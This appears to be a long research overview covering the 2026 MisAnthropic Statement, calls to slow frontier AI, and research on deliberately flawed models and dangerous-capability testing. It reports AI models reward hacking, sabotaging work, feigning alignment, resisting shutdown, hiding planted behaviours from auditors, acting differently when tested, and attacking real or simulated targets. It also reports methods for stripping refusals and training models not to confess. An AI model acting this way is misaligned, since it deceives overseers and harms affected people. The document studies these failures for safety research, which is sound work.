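On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that such AI could put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They also say it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

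An early version of the website lists 92 signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks put the number at more than 1,000 by 24 November. The first 92 include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement to advance AI as fast as possible. A few signatories run their own AI companies. People with such different views could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and signing the statement doesn't require them to.

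The Center backed the statement with three charges, which *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and the company's own filing supports this. Another is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. This is true. Both facts make it harder to trust a safety company to put safety first when that is expensive, and the argument from influence depends on that trust. But neither shows that such a company doesn't need frontier models.

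The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more open to dispute. In October, Anthropic had faced similar criticism over a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that Anthropic wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the wording to clarify the states' role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this reply and finds it inadequate.

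The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the statement. Amodei had already answered many of the same complaints in his October reply to Calvin. thezvi recounts that Amodei cited decisions made at some expense to the company, including strict filters on biological topics, a delay to its Mythos model, a dispute with the US defence department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

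Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had made many mistakes but that its record supported its overall strategy. He said it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. This addresses the accusation of hypocrisy, but leaves open whether the company's presence at the frontier has improved rivals' safety more than it has sped up their development.

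### Do the calls to slow down withdraw the original argument?

By then the developers' own position had changed. In July 2026 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

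*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the letter's signatures from 28 July. It lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Pachocki also signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both companies endorsed the letter, but stresses that it did not call for a slowdown at that time. Employees can sign a request for a future slowdown and keep working at full speed, so the letter is better evidence of their fears than of any change in their work.

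Amodei went further in September, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators questioned the timing, saying that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight shortly before they sold shares. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

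In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He presented the delay and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also called for binding laws, writing that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

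These changes qualify the original argument without withdrawing it. Amodei still believes that a careful company should build frontier models, and that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. But he has given up hope that good example and competition for staff and customers will be enough to make the whole industry safe. In the terms of the payoff table, he now asks for the fine. He has also shown that a leading company can hold back for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, which makes it harder for any developer to claim that competition leaves it no choice.

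Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's 2023 essay suggests that it might be hard to recognize this in time. In the worst case the company considered, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, and so must not build one. But it warned that this case might look just like the most hopeful one until very powerful systems exist.

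## What is learned by building a model with a deliberate flaw?

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model organism to study a dangerous failure before it appears in a frontier model. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed making this a major branch of safety research, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were most worried about deception, such as a model that behaves well in training so that its developer will release it, then pursues a different aim. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about such failures, and that researchers were choosing their methods based on philosophical arguments.

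Deception is hard to study because a model that is good at it will pass the tests for it. Researchers who build deception into a model know it is there, so they can check whether a test detects it.

### From a feared flaw to a test

Researchers start by choosing a flaw and defining it precisely enough to measure. In one experiment that Hubinger and colleagues suggested, every training conversation includes a label marking it as training and an instruction to tell users that the AI hates them. Training rewards helpful and harmless answers, so the model scores well only by ignoring the instruction. The researchers then change the label to mark the conversation as real use and check whether the model becomes hostile. They also give the model a private space for reasoning, which training does not score, to provide some evidence of why it acted as it did.

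Researchers usually plant the flaw by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples can be conversations that demonstrate the flaw or thousands of invented documents that describe the model as having it.

Researchers then check that the flaw is there and that it appears only where they intended. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measure how often the model misbehaves on prompts that contain the trigger (*r*) and on comparable prompts that don't (*r*<sub>c</sub>). A hypothetical model with an *r* of 90% and an *r*<sub>c</sub> of 3% would have learned to respond to the trigger. If its *r*<sub>c</sub> were 88%, it would misbehave most of the time with or without the trigger.

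Researchers can also check their results against a control model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five flawed versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, including one that argues against being shut down and one that stops partway through a task. Each has a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers, so a difference between the two comes from the flaw and not from the extra training.

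Finally, the researchers ask people or automated tools to find the flaw, or apply safety training and check whether it has gone.

Hubinger and colleagues ranked the results of building deliberately flawed models by how much the experimenters had helped to produce the flaw. The weakest result shows only that a model can misbehave when somebody trains or tells it to. A flaw that appears during ordinary training is more worrying, and one that appears despite training designed to prevent it is the most worrying. The researchers planned to start with a lot of help and gradually give less.

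### Hidden triggers and hidden aims

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and measured their behaviour with and without it. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train against them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all of these methods. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the cue, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

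*Sleeper Agents* showed that deception deliberately trained into a model could survive safety training. Its lead author had written in 2023 that if safety training removed the deception from every such model, this would be evidence that the problem was unlikely in practice. The experiment ruled out that reassurance and gave researchers a reason to look for hidden behaviour instead of relying on training to remove it, but it did not produce a fix.

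In a 2025 Anthropic study, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, which was to please the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They then asked teams that had not been told the objective to find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret.

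Success on one model is weak evidence of success on others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, and chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

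The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. With the same tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of investigations on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all once those models had gone through the tougher training against confession. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped the human teams in 2025, helped the agent little.

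These experiments led to better ways of choosing tests. An auditor can now try a tool on dozens of known flaws before relying on it to check a new model. But this is useful only if the planted flaws resemble the ones auditors will find in new models.

### Planted flaws can be easier to find than real ones

A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that the early experiments would be strong evidence of what happens "in the wild", and later work has given that doubt some support.

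*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared each of 33 deliberately altered models with the same model before fine-tuning, measuring their internal activity on unrelated web text. The differences often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. An agent that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose as an agent that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the behaviour harder to plant. A flaw acquired during ordinary, varied training might leave no such trace.

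Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily a planted flaw can be found. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that examine a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. It was generally harder still in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. They conclude that there is substantial doubt about whether current planted flaws can stand in for real ones.

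Crude training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions. Planting the rule had reduced the models' general chat quality to 85.7% of its original level and their score for natural-looking reasoning to 46.7%. Planting the same rules by a gentler method restored much of what the models had lost. One tool for uncovering the rule also improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

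Wang and colleagues also suggest blending the flawed model with the original. If *W*<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights and *W*<sub>flaw</sub> for the weights after planting, the blended model has the weights

*W* = (1 − *q*)·*W*<sub>0</sub> + *q*·*W*<sub>flaw</sub>

The flaw is at full strength when *q* is 1 and absent when *q* is 0. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the flaw but undoes much of the accidental damage.

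The objection that planted flaws are artificial weakens some conclusions more than others. One artificial exception is enough to disprove the claim that safety training always removes hidden behaviour, and *Sleeper Agents* supplied one. The objection is more serious for tests of detection tools, because a tool that found every planted flaw might still miss a natural one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

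In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned models on code with security weaknesses, and the models developed other flaws that they had not been trained to have. On questions unrelated to programming, they said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen models.

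Other kinds of bad training data have similar effects. According to a forum post, *Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference*, OpenAI found that GPT-4o, after training on wrong answers about subjects such as car maintenance, also misbehaved on subjects such as finance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its later scores on particular questions. That might eventually let a developer identify problems before training.

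*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to assert the same 12 false facts. One instructs the model to give the false answer, and the other presents it with a version of the world where that answer is true. For all 12 facts, the instructed model was more misaligned on the questions from Betley's experiment, though for some the gap was tiny. So the misalignment seems to come partly from training a model to contradict what it has already learned, and not just from the falsehood.

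The effect may also depend on the model's ability. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports that it was weak in the small Qwen3-4B, so the experiments switched to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This fits the claim that tests on weak models can miss a problem. But the two models come from different companies, so size may not explain the difference.

The best-known remedy is inoculation prompting. While training on the bad examples, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model it is a malicious assistant. The examples then fit the instruction, and training changes the model's behaviour less once the instruction is removed. Another remedy is to train the misaligned model further on good examples. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* used 6,000 examples of secure code for this.

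### When the flaw emerges in training

Anthropic's November 2025 study, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, was much less contrived. The researchers did not train the model on examples of the broad misbehaviour they wanted to study. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the team told the model about possible reward hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training, in which those hacks earned a high score.

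The models learned to cheat on the tasks. They also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests, sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people or pretending to share their developer's aims. Reading the documents alone had not raised their misalignment score, so learning to cheat appears to have caused the misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov summarise three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the reward hacking, more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Other researchers have since compared remedies on smaller models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes tests on Qwen3-4B of inoculation prompting and penalties for detected hacks. With the best of these measures, models performed about as well as those trained on tasks without the loophole.

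The flaw in Anthropic's study was still not entirely natural. The company reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without hints or documents. Its training methods and Claude's weights are also private, so outsiders could not check whether the result held elsewhere.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment in March 2026 with four open models. For comparison, they also ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. Among models that had learned about the hacks only from documents, the two Olmo models began to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. In the worst of these runs, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The comparison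 model had also drifted towards misalignment, so the effect of cheating was less certain here than in the larger Olmo model.

They also found that a training setting which keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour led some models to cheat while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the task properly. Anthropic had not described this effect. If it also occurs in commercial training, it could mislead developers who check on a model by reading its reasoning.

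Yudelson and Ivanov then left out the documents and hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with loopholes, and both discovered ways to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The cheating spread to some new tasks, but the training produced almost no broad misalignment, even on the tests Anthropic had used.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | Broad misalignment |
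|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Examples of insecure code to imitate | Clear in several models |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Information about hacks, and tasks with loopholes | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Information about hacks, and tasks with loopholes | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Tasks with loopholes | Almost none |

Yudelson and Ivanov's two models both became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned directly on bad examples, so neither was immune. They think the documents may matter by teaching a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. But their training may also have been too short or too focused on software. The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show the cause.

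A planted flaw may exaggerate what ordinary training would produce. Not every model that learns to cheat turns hostile, though a developer who had seen only Betley's result might expect that. But the planted flaw alerted researchers to a danger that Anthropic then found in a setup much closer to commercial training, and inoculation prompting is a proposed remedy for both.

### Fixing flaws that nobody planted

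Many flaws are already present in models that anyone can download. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured ten of them in small released models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong). They then assigned five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find remedies for each flaw. The agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, and they tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

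They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it would have gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, for a result of 50%. The team ran several tests for each flaw and combined the results so that a method with no gain on one test got an overall score of zero.

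The best methods achieved 96% of the possible improvement for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten flaws, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the flaws and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every flaw. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents typically tried about 150 methods per flaw. Choosing the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which was among the reported results. They mostly did so by submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier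 score.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is promising, but the test covered only the ten chosen flaws, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. They plan to do more work on commercial-grade models.

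In one case, a planted flaw changed how researchers worked. Africa and Mani used deliberately misaligned models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) to test consistency training, which teaches a model to respond consistently when the wording of a request changes. They found that the training could reinforce misalignment already in the model. Citing this danger, Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 address all ten flaws together and rejected any remedy that made one of them significantly worse.

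The August study weakens the case for planting common flaws, since existing models already have them. Planting is easier to justify for a flaw that is rare or well hidden. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a failure until someone has built a test for it, and planting an example is one way to build that test.

### Leaks, published recipes and contaminated data

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they were proposing to build models more dangerous than those that would otherwise exist. They thought the risk was small because the best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive on their own. The researchers would also only fine-tune existing models, and they did not expect this to add much ability. They assumed that nobody would release the flawed models to the public. They advised doing the work early, using the smallest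 models that could show each failure, and reconsidering the risks as the research progressed.

Two of those reassurances have since weakened. METR found that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, so a hidden aim planted in a frontier model would be more dangerous in 2026 than in 2023. Researchers also now routinely publish flawed models. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of theirs, Szablewski and colleagues released more than 150, and Yudelson and Ivanov released the models they had trained to cheat. Biologists have a similar dispute about gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

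Many of the published models, such as those that give false information about cake, are too weak or too harmless to matter much. Others could hurt someone if used by mistake. Wang and colleagues released models with planted medical biases, one of which leads a model to choose lower drug doses for Asian patients. A clinic might unknowingly build a product on such a model. None of these papers reports a case, but the experiments were not designed to track how people used the models after downloading them, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

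Researchers have also lost some control over what they were making. A wrong setting led Golechha and colleagues to run a combination of documents and hints they had not planned, and that combination produced their most severely misaligned models. They report no harm, but the same mistake with a frontier model that had access to real tools could be serious.

Researchers already reuse published recipes for building flawed models. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, for example, used the same insecure code as Betley's team. This is not evidence for or against malicious reuse. People who want a harmful model can fine-tune an open one without reading any safety research, so a recipe for ordinary misbehaviour gives them little. They would gain more from a recipe for concealing misbehaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues published the methods they used to train models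 not to confess.

Secrecy also makes results harder to check. The Security Institute's team had to rebuild Anthropic's experiment in the open before it could learn that the effect was inconsistent. As a compromise, Yudelson and Ivanov published their trained models but offered the full code for the training tasks only on request.

Flawed data could also end up in later models, because developers train on internet text, which includes papers and examples about misbehaving AI. Golechha and colleagues think documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's early training, and may already have done so. In their experiment, such documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, although Anthropic had seen no such effect. That stage of training used about 70,000 of these documents and no other text, whereas they would be a tiny share of ordinary training data. The experiment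 therefore shows that the harm is possible at a very high concentration. Researchers could lower the risk by withholding the documents, but this would make it harder for other teams to check their results.

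## Why do tests for dangerous abilities switch the safeguards off?

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues took some comfort that the best models still failed tests of self-replication. For an early test of this kind, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March of that year. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and pass work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether this agent, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself.

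OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the model as ineffective at replicating itself, but adds that the team had not fine-tuned it for replication and that doing so might have changed the result. The failure therefore did not show what a more determined tester could have got GPT-4 to do.

Elicitation means trying to close that gap by getting a model to perform as well as it can, often with its safeguards removed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench.

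### What a refusal hides

A model that refuses a request today, when asked in a particular way, may still be able to carry it out. Users may find another way of asking, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated method of doing so that worked against the best-defended systems. Someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI released scored zero because it always refused. After further training, the model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%, partly because it had become better at biology and partly because it no longer refused. The original zero was therefore a very poor measure of what the model knew.

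Testers usually start by removing refusals and filters. They may then add tools, such as a browser or a command line, and allow the model more computing power or more attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the target software, but on a live system so many failures might give the attacker away.

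The last step is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on the model's ability, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better method that the testers missed. A developer that wants to treat such failures as evidence of safety needs a margin large enough to cover the extra ability that a more skilled or better-funded attacker might draw out.

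Developers use the results of these tests to decide how much protection they need. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical after the model had, among other things, found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them. The company concluded that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as after release.

Training a model not to refuse may also make it less careful about other limits, since Betley's experiments with insecure code suggest that narrow training can change a model's behaviour outside the task it was trained on. The test results are still good evidence of what the model can do, but they are a less reliable guide to how the released version will behave.

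### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as weights that anyone could download and retrain. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a proper test must therefore include the changes a malicious group could plausibly make. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made those changes before such a group could.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

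They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version used a web browser to practise answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions, using a command line and a browser. Many solutions to these puzzles are online, so the researchers blocked the websites that carried them.

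For comparison, the team used OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level of danger in both fields. High is the level below Critical, and in biology it means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared the biology version with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The training helped considerably in biology. The model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and it did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It barely improved at hacking. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model often used its time badly or stopped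 too soon, and in 74% of cases it did not try the browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They thought it might add a little, but not much, to the biological abilities already available in open models.

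That conclusion rests on two comparisons, and the comparison with other open models is easier to challenge. The researchers did not give those models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the alternatives already were. This error would make gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did, which strengthens the case for release. The larger problem is that small increases can add up. If ten developers each release a model only three points better than the last, the tenth is 30 points better than anything available at the start, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say that developers should consider the absolute danger as well as the increase.

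They also list reasons a real attacker might do better, including more varied training data and more elaborate tools. OpenAI both designed and reviewed the test, and it wanted to release the product, although SecureBio's results provided some outside evidence.

The experiment created models that were more dangerous than the one OpenAI released. The company kept their weights private and published only a general description of the training. The risk was modest in 2025 because the models were still no better overall than o3. Applying the same training to a model like Astra would produce something far more valuable to a thief. Containment has also become harder. By July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking tests called ExploitGym, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during them.

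### A laboratory trial with harmless materials

High scores on written questions do not prove that a model could help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet without AI, and 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

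The companies' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous questions, were off during the trial. If they had been on, the trial might have measured how well the classifiers worked rather than how much the models could help.

Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains.

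Hong and colleagues used harmless stand-ins to keep the hazard low. The virus does not cause disease and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the human cells had tested negative for pathogens. The tasks did not build on one another biologically, so even someone who completed all five would not have made anything dangerous. An institutional review board approved the trial, the participants gave written consent, and an advisory board that included biosecurity experts authorised publication.

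These precautions made the trial less realistic. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. Success would not have proved that a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

The result is also less reassuring than the two percentages suggest. The researchers had planned for 18.8% to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. So few people succeeded in either group that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later added an analysis of all the tasks together, which estimated that AI likely multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI hindered people) to 2.62 (AI helped a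 great deal).

The participants also did not get the most out of the models. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They measured what beginners achieved with mid-2025 models after four hours of instruction in using them, whereas Wallace and colleagues measured what a model could do after experts trained it for the purpose. A developer needs both kinds of evidence, because a model can contain a lot of knowledge without being much use to a novice.

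Stand-ins suit biology tests because the model only gives advice, and a person does the work in a room and with materials that the researchers control. A hacking agent takes the actions itself, so testing it on a real target means attacking that target.

### What if the model notices the test?

A safe test is usually artificial, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can lead the model to hold back on a test of ability, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*, or to appear more cooperative than it is.

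In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They had trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

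Training for ability can encourage models to reason about scoring and oversight. OpenAI found that o3 and later models did this more as their reinforcement learning progressed, in games as well as in safety tests.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the latest figures on 3 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they compared six models' written reasoning during a test of whether an agent respects warnings with their reasoning in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

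All six models respected warnings less often under test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better under test. The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It heeded the warning 61.3% of the time when it guessed correctly that it should, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it took the warning for one of them.

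An artificial test can thus make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are a small sample and that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Their count also leaves out any model that noticed the test but didn't write that it had. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

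One remedy is to make tests more lifelike. Anthropic bases some scenarios on records of real internal work and supports them with realistic computer systems. But in December 2026 OpenAI warned that even replayed conversations can look wrong to a model if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. Test environments can also reveal a lot about their owners. When AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox in April 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

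Testers can also use real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Running a product on an isolated machine endangers nobody directly, but if the model discovers an unknown flaw, the testers know something that could harm every user of the product until its maker fixes the flaw.

Testers could also buy such flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That test would be cheap and entirely realistic, but it would use other people's systems without their consent.

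In AISI's own unfiltered tests with internet access, agents did begin to attack real targets, which the programmer Willison found entirely unsurprising.

### Live tests and full simulations

In a full simulation, testers build or control everything the agent can reach, including the websites, accounts and people it appears to deal with. On 28 September 2026 AISI published results from a simulation in which it watched for supply-chain attacks, where an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Nobody had asked the agents to carry out such an attack, and the targets were outside their task.

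An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the attacks, so the tests exposed no real software projects.

By contrast, OpenAI had reported from its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

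These findings are compatible because a model can behave better across a wide range of work and still behave worse in a hacking exercise that offers it a tempting shortcut. Neither rate measures how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. The 29.2% applies to one scenario with the filters off, and the proportion of real tasks that resemble it is unknown.

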